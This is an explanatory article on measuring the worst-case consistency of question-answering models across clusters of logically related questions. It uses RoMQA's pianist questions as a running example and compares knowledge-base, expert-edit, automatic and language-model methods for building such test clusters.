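# Worst-case consistency of question-answering models across logically related questions, and how to measure it

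## What a worst-case score measures

Researchers usually test a question-answering system on many separate questions and report its average score. To compute a worst-case score, they instead group questions whose correct answers logically depend on one another into clusters, take the lowest score in each cluster, and average those lowest scores. A system that misses one question in most clusters can have a good average and a poor worst-case score.

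Zhong, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *RoMQA*, a benchmark whose questions come from the public fact database Wikidata, give a cluster of three questions about pianists. In slightly simplified wording, they are:

- Which Western classical pianists were born in Paris?
- Who was a pianist born in Paris?
- Which Western classical pianists were not born in Paris?

All three questions draw on the same set of constraints, which are conditions an answer must meet or must not meet: being a pianist, being born in Paris, and playing Western classical music. The first question requires all three. The second drops the requirement about music, and the third asks for a classical pianist who was not born in Paris. Anne Queffélec, a classical pianist born in Paris, is therefore a correct answer to the first two questions but not the third. David Fray, a classical pianist born in Tarbes, is a correct answer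 only to the third.

A system that finds Queffélec by interpreting each condition should be able to handle a question that drops or reverses one. But a system can also find her by matching the words "pianist" and "Paris" to a text that contains both. Matching works well enough for the first two questions, but on the third it returns Queffélec again, even though that question excludes her.

However, the third question requires facts about other people, such as Fray's birthplace, so a system might understand the question and still answer it badly because it lacks a fact. After one bad answer in a cluster, the tester therefore needs further evidence to tell a failure of understanding from a gap in knowledge.

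### Two kinds of system

The simplest way to get an answer is to ask a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Any facts it has are stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) calls this "closed-book question answering" when the model can't consult outside sources, and compares letting it do so to an open-book exam.

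The open-book alternative is a retrieve-then-read system, which searches a collection of documents for passages that look relevant and passes them, along with the question, to a model that reads them and answers. For example, to decide whether the composer Gilbert Amy is a pianist born in Paris, one system that Zhong and colleagues tested runs a keyword search for documents under his name. A second search tool turns the question and each sentence of those documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and keeps the sentences whose numbers are close enough to the question's. A language model then reads the name, the question and the remaining sentences and classifies Amy as an answer or not.

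Such a system can fail in the search or in the reading, and a negative constraint makes both harder. Hardly any text states that David Fray was not born in Paris, so the search has to find the sentence that says he was born in Tarbes, and the reader has to infer from it that he was not born in Paris.

In newer systems, the model plans its own searches, reads the results and searches again. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes this agentic retrieval from one-shot retrieval. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) attributes the change partly to models' poor use of the passages they receive. A cluster test can score all these designs the same way because it grades only the final answers.

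### Scoring a list of answers

Many questions have more than one correct answer. The answer set is the full set of correct answers, and the median RoMQA question has 11. A list of answers can be partly correct, so grading it takes more than marking it right or wrong.

Suppose the answer key lists 20 pianists born in Paris. A system returns a ranked list of 12 names. Nine are correct, and eight of those are in the top ten. The usual measures have the following values.

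| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Correct names returned, divided by all names returned | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| Recall | Correct names returned, divided by the size of the answer set | 9/20 = 0.45 |
| F1 | Twice the correct names returned, divided by the names returned plus the size of the answer set | 18/32 = 0.56 |
| Exact match | 1 if the list and the answer set are identical, otherwise 0 | 0 |
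| Precision at 10 | Correct names among the first ten, divided by ten | 8/10 = 0.80 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. It is low when a system misses many correct answers as well as when it gives many wrong ones. For example, a system that returned only one name, a correct one, would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.05 and an F1 of about 0.10. Papers often multiply these scores by 100, so 0.56 appears as 56.

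Exact match is far harsher, since a system that found 19 of the 20 pianists, with no wrong names, would still get 0. Zhong and colleagues call this measure "accuracy", which in most other papers means the share of questions answered correctly. The two meanings agree when a question has one correct answer and the system gives a single answer. In that case, precision, recall and F1 are also 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

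Precision at 10 suits questions with very long answer sets. Someone who asks for British footballers probably wants some examples, not a complete list, and a system may be unable to write out thousands of names. But the measure does not penalize omissions, so ten correct names earn full marks whether the answer set holds 20 people or 2,000. If fewer than ten correct answers exist, no list of ten names can earn full marks.

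The choice of measure can change which question in a cluster scores worst. A broad question, such as the one about Paris-born pianists of any kind, has many correct answers, so it may have the lowest recall in its cluster and the highest precision at 10.

### Closed and open settings

In the closed setting, the tester gives the system a list of candidates, 100 in RoMQA, and the system selects the ones that answer the question. Wrong candidates can satisfy some of the question's constraints, so Fray might well be a candidate for the question about classical pianists born in Paris. F1 scores from this setting need careful interpretation because a system can earn points without understanding the question. If 20 of the 100 candidates are correct and the system selects all 100, its recall is 1, its precision is 0.20 and its F1 is 0.33.

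The open setting supplies no candidates, so the system must produce the names itself from the roughly 2.9 million people, places and other entities in RoMQA. Zhong and colleagues point out that a person would answer the third pianist question by taking the set of Western classical pianists and subtracting the set of people born in Paris. Both sets are too large for a handful of retrieved passages to contain.

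*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that write answer keys, makes much the same distinction. Judging a given candidate takes one yes-or-no decision, while writing out the whole set requires thinking of each member and deciding when to stop. Missing names are also harder for a reader to spot than wrong ones, which are visible on the page, because finding a missing name means redoing the search.

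The closed setting is independent of closed-book answering. "Closed setting" refers to the list of candidates, and "closed-book" refers to the lack of documents. A language model that answers from memory can therefore work through a list of 100 candidates, and a retrieval system can be given an open question.

### Three meanings of consistency

Researchers use "consistency" for several different properties. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Consistency in Language Models* and found that there is no commonly agreed definition and that some definitions contradict each other.

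One meaning of consistency is that a system gives the same answer when someone rewords the question. "Who was a pianist born in Paris?" and "Name a pianist whose birthplace is Paris" should return the same people. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, test for this by generating paraphrases of each question and discarding any that fail either of two automatic checks that the meaning is unchanged. Users also want the answer to change when the meaning of the question calls for it. A system that returned the same ten names for any question containing the word "pianist" would be stable under rewording but would not meet this second requirement. Under *SCORE* (2026), a method for evaluating answers to questions about hazards, the answer should stay the same when the question is paraphrased but change when the hazard or location changes.

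Another meaning is compatibility, which holds when the system's answers can all be true together. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a model that answered yes when asked whether a magpie is a bird and whether a bird has wings, but no when asked whether a magpie has wings. In the pianist cluster, a system's answers would be incompatible if it listed Queffélec under both the first question and the third. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) defines compatibility formally. Its method translates each answer into a logical formula, adds formulas for the facts the model was given, and uses a solver to check whether all the formulas can be true together.

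The remaining meaning is that the system answers every question in the cluster correctly. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) introduced this as "contrast consistency". Each cluster there is a test question plus slightly edited versions of it, and the edit usually changes the correct answer. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) gives an example with two questions. One is which of two plant genera, Marsilea or Brabejum, has more species, and the other is which has fewer. A model that answers "Marsilea" to both has 50% accuracy on the pair but scores zero for the cluster.

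A worst-case score measures correctness across a whole cluster of related questions. When each answer is either right or wrong, it equals the all-correct rate, which is the share of clusters in which every answer is right. When answers are lists scored with F1, a cluster gets partial credit even if its weakest list is only half right.

Requiring every answer in a cluster to be correct is stricter than requiring the answers to be compatible. True statements cannot contradict one another, so a fully correct cluster is also compatible, but a system can give compatible answers that are wrong. For example, a system that wrongly places David Fray's birth in Paris can list him under the first two questions and leave him out of the third. These answers are consistent with one another, but all three are wrong. *Time as Structure* (2026) gives a legal example with six questions about one case, including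 when a claim was presented, when the deadline fell, how many days late the claim was and whether it was in time. A system that misreads the presentation date but calculates correctly from it will give six compatible answers, several of them false.

Compatibility is still useful in practice because a tester can check it without knowing the correct answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses the example of a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. The forecaster must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although nobody can yet tell which. A contradiction therefore proves that the system has failed the cluster, but compatible answers are very weak evidence that it has passed.

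A worst-case score is less closely linked to consistency under rewording. A system can give the same wrong answer however a question is worded, and it can answer all three pianist questions correctly as printed but fail when one is reworded. The score measures both correctness and consistency under rewording if the tester makes a cluster out of rewordings and requires a correct answer to each, as Faghih and colleagues do in what they call the strict score.

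"Consistency" has other meanings too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean that a system behaves the same way each time it runs the same task. Readers cannot interpret a published "consistency" figure until they know which of these properties the researchers measured.

### Who needs a worst-case score

A worst-case score is useful to people who ask linked questions and act on all the answers. Salla and colleagues give the examples of clinical workups, legal case analysis and checking scientific hypotheses, where users refine and branch from one question to the next. A clinic might ask for its patients on a certain drug, then for those who also have kidney disease, then for those who do not. One bad list could put a patient in the wrong group. An average score doesn't show how often this happens because it ignores how the errors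 are distributed. If a system answers 80% of the questions correctly across 100 clusters of three, its 60 errors could fill 20 clusters and leave 80 without errors, or they could fall in 60 different clusters and leave only 40. Rabanser and colleagues similarly object that average success rates cannot distinguish a system that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. They contrast this with aviation and nuclear engineering, where certification explicitly addresses rare failures.

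Even if users only ever ask one question at a time, developers have a reason to look at the worst-case score as well as the average. Test questions often share the quirks of the training questions, so a model can raise its average by learning those quirks. In DROP, a reading test that Gardner and colleagues examined, the most frequent answer to a "how many" question is 2, and a model that learns this gains marks by guessing 2. It loses those marks if it is scored on its worst answer in a cluster where the right number changes from one question to the next. Gardner and colleagues concede that success on a cluster is weaker evidence than failure, because a few questions can expose a shortcut but cannot show that a model has none.

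## Building clusters from a knowledge base

To score a cluster by its worst answer, a tester needs questions whose logical relations are known and a correct answer set for each. A knowledge base can supply both because it stores facts in a uniform format, so a program can combine them into questions and look up the answers. Zhong and colleagues built the RoMQA clusters from Wikidata, a volunteer-edited knowledge base, in several steps, and the pianist cluster illustrates each one.

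### From facts to groups of constraints

Wikidata records a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. For example, one triple links Gilbert Amy to "pianist" through the relation "occupation". Removing the subject or object from a triple leaves a constraint. Without its subject, this triple becomes "has the occupation pianist", which Amy and all other recorded pianists satisfy. Without its object, it becomes "is an occupation of Gilbert Amy".

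Zhong and colleagues wanted text to support their questions, so they used T-REx, a collection that links Wikidata triples to sentences. The sentences later serve as gold evidence, the passages known to support the correct answers. This choice reduces coverage, because a fact is usable only if it is in Wikidata and software has matched it to a sentence.

The next step groups constraints that share at least two answers. "Is a pianist" and "was born in Paris" belong together because Gilbert Amy and Claude Helffer meet both. "Plays Western classical music" can join them because Anne Queffélec and Lily Maisky meet all three.

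RoMQA requires the constraints in a cluster to share at least two answers because a single shared answer may be a coincidence. If one pianist had also been a chess champion, a threshold of one would put piano and chess in the same cluster and produce questions that hardly anyone would ask. Zhong and colleagues discard such groups as possibly spurious, though two coincidences are still enough to meet the threshold. The threshold also ensures that any question made only of positive constraints from the cluster has at least two correct answers, since all the constraints share them. As a result, RoMQA excludes positive questions with exactly one answer, which are common in real use.

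Zhong and colleagues also discarded groups with fewer than three constraints, because they allow too few variations. From the rest, they randomly chose 10,000 clusters for training and 15,000 for evaluation.

### Thinning out common relations

A few relations, such as "country", account for a large part of Wikidata. Without a correction they would dominate the questions too. The program therefore removes a constraint that uses relation *x* with probability

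$$r(x) = 1 - \sqrt{\min\left(1, \frac{\bar{P}}{P(x)}\right)}$$

where *P(x)* is the share of all triples that use the relation and *P̄* is the average of that share over all relations. Constraints with a relation of average frequency or below always stay. A relation four times as common as the average loses half its constraints, and one a hundred times as common loses 90%. The square root makes the thinning fairly gentle. Without it, every over-common relation would shrink to the average, whereas with it the relation that started at a hundred times the average is still at ten times.

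The program then samples up to ten of the remaining constraints, again favoring rare relations. Occupation, place of birth and genre are among the most common relations in Wikidata, so the pianist cluster was selected even though this preference made it less likely.

The thinning widens the range of topics, but the resulting mix of questions matches neither the contents of Wikidata nor what people ask. A score on RoMQA is therefore not an estimate of how often a system would fail its users.

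### Dropping and negating constraints

The program forms up to five logical queries from each cluster. For each query, it copies the cluster's constraints, removes constraints with probability 0.1 and negates them with probability 0.1. In the pianist example, the unchanged constraints give a query for classical pianists born in Paris. Removing the music constraint gives a query for pianists of any kind born in Paris, and negating the birthplace constraint gives one for classical pianists born elsewhere.

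The program then deletes redundant constraints, as in "American presidents born in the US", where the birthplace adds almost nothing. Next, it keeps a random selection of at most four constraints and discards any query with 5,000 or more answers as too general. Most finished questions have two positive constraints and at most one negative. Every cluster starts with at least three constraints, and a removal rate of 10% would rarely make queries that short, so the later selection must account for most of the shortening.

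Zhong and colleagues explain in their preprint that negations are rare because early trials with many of them produced unnatural questions. If the program negates each constraint independently, 27% of three-constraint queries contain at least one negation (1 − 0.9³), and 3% contain two or more. At a negation rate of 0.3, those figures would be 66% and 22%, and workers would often have to write questions about, for example, pianists who were not born in Paris and do not play classical music.

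Negated questions best expose a system that only matches words. When a query loses a constraint, every correct answer to the original query is still correct, so a system that repeats its old list gets partial credit. When a constraint is negated instead, the two answer sets don't overlap, and the old list scores zero. If each constraint has a 10% chance of being negated, and a cluster has five queries with three constraints each, about one cluster in five would contain no negation (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). The worst-case score on such a cluster wouldn't test how the system handles "not".

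### Writing and checking the questions

Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk turned the queries into English. For the third pianist question, a worker would see two true statements about an unnamed person (pianist, Western classical music) and one false one (born in Paris), in random order, with a few sample answers. Workers were told to cover every statement, to avoid copying the order or exact words, and to write as if asking another person to search for the answers.

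Two more workers then checked each question against its constraints. Zhong and colleagues kept a question only if everyone agreed, which removed 11% of the questions. They then dropped clusters with fewer than three questions left. They also inspected ten questions from each worker in every batch of 500, and if two or more were wrong, they sent the worker's whole share of the batch back for rewriting.

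Generating the questions from templates would have cost much less than paying workers at least $15 an hour to write them. But a system trained on template questions can learn where the template puts its "not" without learning to handle other phrasings. Human wording also makes the questions more like ones people would ask. Zhong and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions from RoMQA and 1,000 from each of three other datasets, and had three people rate each question. The raters found the RoMQA questions significantly more natural than those in HotpotQA and ComplexWebQuestions, two earlier collections of multi-step questions.

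The drawback is that questions within a cluster differ in wording as well as logic. If a system answers two pianist questions correctly and fails the third, the cause may be the negation or clumsy phrasing. The third question as published also has a typo, "classical mucic pianist". To separate the two causes, a tester could have one person write the whole cluster in parallel wording, or have several people word each question.

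The workers who verified the questions checked only that the wording matched the constraints. The answer sets come from the facts recorded in the knowledge base, so this check does not correct errors in them.

### Size and discrepancies

RoMQA has 28,000 questions, with 11,000 for training, 7,000 for development and 11,000 for testing (these figures are rounded). Questions have a mean of 108.6 correct answers, about ten times the median, because a minority have hundreds or thousands. The paper gives conflicting figures for some other details.

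| Detail | One figure | Another figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest questions in a cluster | 3 (main text) | 4 (appendix) |
| Most questions in a cluster | 5 (main text) | 6 (appendix, as a rough limit) |
| Most constraints in a question | 4 (main text) | 7 (appendix) |
| Mean pieces of evidence per question | 41.6, with a median of 24 (introduction) | 52 (comparison with other datasets) |

The pianist cluster printed in the paper has three questions, so it would fail the appendix's minimum of four. The word "questions" in the appendix may be a mistake for "constraints", since the chart cited there counts constraints per cluster. The paper's charts of constraints per question stop at four, which supports the main text.

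The number of clusters is also unclear. One training run in the preprint uses one question from each cluster, for a total of 2,695 questions. That implies 2,695 training clusters of about four questions each, far fewer than the 10,000 chosen earlier. Discarding 11% of the questions cannot explain the difference.

These details matter because a cluster with more questions has more chances to contain a failure. It is safest to count the questions per cluster in the data itself. According to the instructions published with Zhong and colleagues' code, users must either rebuild the data from the workers' questions, Wikidata and T-REx or download a copy from a third party. Someone who rebuilds it from a newer version of Wikidata may get different answer sets. The test answers are not public, so testers have to use the development set to examine individual clusters.

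### How missing facts corrupt negated questions

The program finds the classical pianists who were not born in Paris by taking all recorded classical pianists and removing those whose recorded birthplace is Paris. A pianist with no recorded birthplace therefore counts as a correct answer, even if she was born in Paris.

Subtraction relies on what database researchers call the closed-world assumption, that any statement missing from the knowledge base is false. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, contrast it with the open-world assumption, under which a missing statement may be true or false. Their example is a query for Nobel Peace Prize winners who are not US citizens. The query returns every winner without a recorded US citizenship under the closed-world assumption, but it must return nobody under the open-world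 assumption, because any winner might hold a US citizenship that the knowledge base doesn't record. A company's list of its own employees may be complete enough for the closed-world assumption, but large knowledge bases built from web sources usually are not.

One missing fact can cause errors in several answer sets in the same cluster. For example, Wikidata might list Anne Queffélec as a classical pianist but lack her birthplace.

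| Question | Is she a correct answer? | Is she in the answer key? |
|---|---|---|
| Classical pianists born in Paris | Yes | No |
| Pianists born in Paris | Yes | No |
| Classical pianists not born in Paris | No | Yes |

A system that treats her correctly every time would lose marks on all three questions, because it would include her in the first two answers, where the key omits her, and leave her out of the third, where the key wrongly lists her. If Wikidata instead lacked only the fact that she plays classical music, she would be missing from the first answer set and the other two would be correct. A missing fact removes a person from the key for every question that requires it and adds them to the key for every question that forbids it, provided they meet the other constraints. Because a worst-case score depends on the weakest answer, a single incorrect key can lower it.

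Wikidata's records of people often lack a birthplace. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) found that 64% of 6.5 million people had none in August 2026. *Gender Gap Through Time and Space* (2015) found that 76% of 2.6 million people had none. The rate in RoMQA is probably lower, because T-REx covers people someone has written at least a sentence about, and their records are likely to be fuller than average. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that Wikidata is incomplete, but they do not estimate how many of their negated questions this affects.

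A manual check shows that gaps do reach RoMQA's answer keys. In *Inter-Passage Verification for Multi-evidence Multi-answer QA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) inspected 100 of their system's answers that the key counted as wrong. They found that 52 were real errors, 26 were correct but missing from the key, and 22 differed from a listed answer only in name or level of detail. This check can't find the error specific to negation, where the key wrongly includes people, because a system that rightly omits them leaves no answer to inspect.

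A tester can avoid part of the problem by accepting someone as "not born in Paris" only if Wikidata records a different birthplace. This relies on what Razniewski and colleagues call the partial completeness assumption, that if a knowledge base has at least one value for a person and a relation, it has all of them. The assumption suits birthplaces because everyone has exactly one. David Fray stays in the answer set because his recorded birthplace is Tarbes, while a pianist without a recorded birthplace drops out. The tester should neither reward nor penalize a system for naming that pianist, because she may well have been born outside Paris. Vague records need care, since a recorded birthplace of "France" does not rule out Paris.

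The same fix fails for relations with many values. One RoMQA question asks for linebackers who played for the Chicago Bears but not for the Carolina Panthers. Every candidate has at least one recorded team, the Bears, so the rule would accept all of them even if their records omit other teams. For such questions, a tester needs a source known to be complete, such as the Panthers' full list of past players.

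Another solution is to invent the world that the questions describe. *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* (2026) uses a test called LIMIT+, which has 50,000 artificial entities and a document for each that lists its attributes. If an attribute isn't listed, the entity doesn't have it, so subtracting one set of entities from another gives exact answers. This makes the test less realistic, since real documents rarely list everything that is true of a person.

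### Two datasets without clusters

Other datasets have questions with many answers but do not group the questions for worst-case scoring. *QAMPARI* (Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) has about 62,000 training questions and 2,000 development and test questions, built from Wikidata and Wikipedia tables. Every question has at least five answers, and the average is 13. Some questions combine two constraints, such as films with a given producer and a given director. Others chain two relations, as in "Who are the directors of movies produced by Eric Newman?"

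QAMPARI has no negated questions, so it never makes an answer key by subtracting one list of names from another, and missing facts can't add wrong names to a key that way. They can still leave correct names out. Crowd workers checked the listed answers in the development and test sets against Wikipedia and confirmed 96.6% of them. But when one of the researchers spent up to 12 minutes per question looking for further answers to 200 test questions, they found some for 70% of the questions, and an average of about three per question across all 200. QAMPARI scores every question separately, but a tester could make a small cluster from a question with two constraints by adding a question for each constraint alone.

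Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *MONACO*, built their benchmark, MoNaCo, from people's questions instead of a knowledge base. Crowd workers wrote the 1,315 questions for imagined users such as a history professor or an amateur chef. One question is whether left-wing parties in European countries are more likely than right-wing ones to be headed by women. Other workers split each question into steps and answered the resulting 90,773 smaller questions from Wikipedia. Of these, 8,549 have lists as answers, with an average of about 16 items each.

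MoNaCo handles negative conditions differently from RoMQA. Its 40,125 yes-or-no questions let a program select the items for which the answer was "no", and workers could mark a question as unanswerable when Wikipedia lacked the information. They did so for 4.5% of the smaller questions in the final data. Missing information therefore has a separate label from "no", although a worker may still answer "no" when a page doesn't mention something.

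Like QAMPARI, MoNaCo has no clusters for worst-case scoring. Wolfson and colleagues grade each final answer separately and average the results. The smaller questions within a problem are logically related mostly because the answer to one supplies the subject of the next. Unlike the pianist questions, they do not vary a shared set of constraints, so grouping them would mainly measure how errors carry from one step to the next.

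## Building clusters by editing questions and applying logical rules

Testers without a suitable knowledge base can derive related questions from existing ones. Six logical relations cover most of the clusters they might want. In the table, A and B are the correct answer sets of the first and second questions, and C is the answer set of a third question that combines the first two.

| Relation | Questions | Rule |
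|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Which pianists were born in Paris? Which people born in Paris were pianists? | A and B are identical |
| Subset | Which classical pianists were born in Paris? Which pianists were born in Paris? | Every member of A is in B |
| Exclusion | Which pianists were born in Paris? Which pianists were born in Tarbes? | A and B share no members |
| Negation | Which pianists were born in Paris? Which pianists were not born in Paris? | A and B share no members, and together they contain every pianist |
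| Intersection | Which pianists were born in Paris? Which pianists play classical music? Combined: which pianists born in Paris play classical music? | C contains exactly the people who are in both A and B |
| Union | Which pianists were born in Paris? Which pianists were born in Tarbes? Combined: which pianists were born in Paris or Tarbes? | C contains exactly the people who are in A, B or both |

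Equivalence, negation, intersection and union let a builder work out the new answer set exactly from known ones, although negation (pianists not born in Paris, for example) also requires a list of all pianists. Subset and exclusion only limit which answers the new set can contain. For example, a list of every pianist born in Paris doesn't show which of them play classical music.

Some of the rules apply only to complete lists. If a system names ten pianists per question, its ten classical pianists need not appear among its ten pianists of any kind, so a mismatch does not prove the system inconsistent. The exclusion rule also works on incomplete lists, because a pianist listed under both Paris and Tarbes must be wrong under at least one of them.

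The same relations hold for forecasts, with probabilities in place of sets. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests forecasters against ten rules of this kind. Under the negation rule, the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't must add up to 100%. Under the intersection rule, a forecaster that gives one event a 70% chance and another 60% must put the chance of both happening between 30% and 60%.

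Some contradictions appear only when three or more answers are compared together. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (Song, Son and Lee, 2025) gives an example with three statements: a train arrives at either 8 or 9, it does not arrive at 8, and it does not arrive at 9. Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot. Someone who builds a cluster and compares its answers only in pairs will miss this kind of contradiction in the answer key.

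### Edits by experts

Gardner and colleagues made their contrast sets by having experts edit existing test items by hand. They define the target of the edits as a local decision boundary. For a test item *x*, this is the set of all items *x′* within a small distance ε of *x*, each with its correct answer *y′*:

$$\{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \varepsilon\}$$

*d* measures how different two items are. Despite its name, the set contains nearby items and their answers, not a line between answers. A contrast set is any sample from this set, usually one in which *y′* differs from the original answer. In practice nobody computes *d*, and the expert judges whether an edit is small. For example, one passage describes Tom as a dissolute alcoholic, so "every other night" is a likely answer to how often he drinks. The edited passage says he keeps very healthy habits, which makes that answer unlikely.

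The experts first list the skills the test should measure. They then pick items from the test set and change each one slightly to test one of those skills. For DROP, they added reasoning steps, reversed meanings (such as by changing "shortest" to "longest") and altered the order of events. Gardner and colleagues advise against watching a model's answers while editing, because the edits then tend to target that model's weaknesses. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes on average, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand. Builders can also make small edits like these to open-domain questions, which come without a passage, or write bundles of questions around shared premises.

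Gardner and colleagues edited ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. Scores were 4.6 to 25.7 points lower on the edited items in all ten. The table shows five of the question-answering datasets.

| Dataset | Measure | Original items | Edited items | All-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | F1 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | F1 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| BoolQ | Accuracy | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
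| ROPES | Exact match | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| MC-TACO | Exact match | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The all-correct rates are not comparable across datasets, since a cluster has one edited item in ROPES and MC-TACO but nearly five in BoolQ.

Lower scores on edited items could mean that the edits made the items harder or introduced mistakes. To check, the researchers answered items from four datasets, each answering only items that others had written. Their scores fell by 3 points or less on three datasets and by 6.8 on Quoref. The model's score fell by 15.1 on Quoref, so harder or faulty items may account for nearly half of that drop. The researchers did not run this check on DROP, where the model's score fell most.

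These results date from 2020, and the models are long out of date. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, on the DROP clusters. o3-mini answered every item correctly in 53.5% of the clusters, compared with 39.0% for the 2020 model.

### Automatic edits

In *Break, Perturb, Build*, Geva, Wolfson and Berant (2021) automated the editing in four steps, which they illustrate with a question about two art galleries.

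1. A language model splits the question into steps. "Which gallery was founded first, Hughes-Donahue Gallery or Art Euphoric?" becomes: find when the first gallery opened, find when the second opened, and pick the earlier.
2. A rule changes one of the steps. Here it replaces "pick the earlier" with "take the difference".
3. Another language model turns the new steps into a question, which asks how many years after Hughes-Donahue Gallery Art Euphoric opened.
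4. The program works out the new answer.

Other rules swap "highest" for "lowest", turn a sum into a difference, drop a step, or add a comparison such as "more than two?". One rule changes "both" to "neither". If two composers both wrote operas, the answer to "did neither write operas?" must be no. But if they didn't both write operas, one of them may still have, so the rule can't determine the new answer.

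When no such shortcut applies, a reading model answers the changed steps one at a time, so the answer key can include its mistakes. This model supplied 62% of the answers for HotpotQA and 6% for DROP. For some questions the program finds only a limit on the answer, which can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. For example, if a question about the sum of two non-negative numbers becomes one about their difference, the new answer can't be larger than the old one.

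Three crowd workers checked each question in a sample. A majority approved 85% of the edited questions for DROP, 89% for HotpotQA and 90.3% for IIRC, a third reading test. Quality depended heavily on the type of edit. On DROP, workers approved 97% of the questions with an added comparison but only 55% of those with a replaced last step. Rare, error-prone types made up a much larger share of the sample than of the full set. Weighting each type by its frequency in the full set raises the approval rate on DROP to about 96%.

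Models did much worse on the edited questions. A model specialized for DROP scored an F1 of 83.5 on the original questions and 65.9 on approved edits. A HotpotQA model fell from 82.2 to 58.1. The DROP model's largest loss, nearly 50 points, was on questions that removed a step, so it often solved a full problem but failed on part of it. The HotpotQA model lost 80 to 90 points on edits that produced yes-or-no questions. Yes-or-no questions make up less than a tenth of its training data, so unfamiliarity may explain much of that loss.

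Geva and colleagues conclude that testers can use the edited questions without checking them, because bad ones account for only a small part of the fall in average scores. With the same mix of edits, the HotpotQA model scored 58.1 on checked questions and 54.5 on unchecked ones. But worst-case scores are much more sensitive to bad questions. A DROP cluster has about ten edited questions, so even if 96% of them are valid, about a third of clusters will contain a bad one, assuming the faults are independent.

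A program can also build clusters from pure logic. In *LogiConBench* (2026), the program starts with abstract statements and adds their negations and their combinations with "and" and "or". It then selects two to five statements that are close together in the resulting network, because distant ones barely constrain each other. Finally, it works out which combinations of true and false are possible and fills the sentences with random nouns, verbs and adjectives. This method can produce unlimited questions with certain answers, but they are not questions anyone would ask in earnest.

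### Variants written by language models

Language models can write variants in any form a builder can describe, but many of the variants fail validation. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *KLEAR* how many variants they lost at each stage. They wanted new versions of Korean multiple-choice questions that require the same knowledge but make it harder to apply. GPT-5.5 listed the facts behind each original question, then wrote new questions meant to rely only on those facts. Without the list, the share of new questions that needed outside knowledge rose from 1.9% to 20.4%.

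GPT-5.5 then audited the 1,964 candidates against eleven criteria, and 68% failed at least one. Not all of these were defective, because uncertainty about a single criterion also counted as a failure. Human annotators later checked 301 questions that had passed the automatic stage and rejected 49 of them (16%). The model revised the rejected questions using the annotators' comments, and 35 then passed, which left 287 in the final set.

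Kim and colleagues also rejected any candidate that a weaker model answered correctly. This helps make an exam hard, but builders who plan to use worst-case scores should avoid it, because selecting questions that one model fails will lower the worst-case scores of similar models.

Automatic judges make mistakes as well. For *RARE* (2026), a test of document retrieval, human reviewers rechecked 240 questions that a language model had screened for logical faults. They found that 59 of the 120 rejected questions were acceptable and 12 of the 120 accepted ones were faulty. A judge's rejection rate is therefore a poor estimate of how many questions are faulty.

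Paraphrases are easier to validate because the answer stays the same. Faghih and colleagues discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, then ran their two checks on meaning. People who compared about 1,250 of the paraphrase pairs agreed that both questions had the same meaning 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset.

Valid questions can still be too easy. Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of DROP and of CondaQA, a reading test about negation. With their first instructions, only 25% of the DROP questions and 37.5% of the CondaQA questions were valid. Revised instructions and automatic filters raised these figures to 88.7% and 72.8%. The DROP figure had been 100% in a trial of 16 questions before a larger sample was tested, so a small pilot can mislead. Researchers who compared the model's passage edits with human ones generally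 preferred the model's because they followed the guidelines better. But the tests built from the model's edits were easier for language models than those built from human edits, and the models' rankings differed between the two, especially by all-correct rate.

For *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025), reviewers read only 10% of the 3,000 model-written examples and judged that sample good. If checking everything takes too much work, reviewers can concentrate on likely faults. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), each fact has ten questions, and reviewers examined a fact by hand if four leading models all failed at least one of its questions. This flagged 237 facts, of which they removed 43. The method suits worst-case scoring because reviewers look for bad questions where they would distort the scores most. But it misses a wrong answer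 key when at least one model happens to give the same wrong answer.

### Comparing the routes

The knowledge-base route, which Zhong and colleagues used for RoMQA, has different strengths from the others.

| Route | Cost | Naturalness | Certainty of answers | Range of relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | Moderate, mainly for people to word and check the questions | Good if people write the wording | Depends on complete records, especially for negation | All six, but only for recorded facts |
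| Expert edits | High, one to three minutes of expert time per edit | High | High when a passage contains the facts | Anything the expert thinks of |
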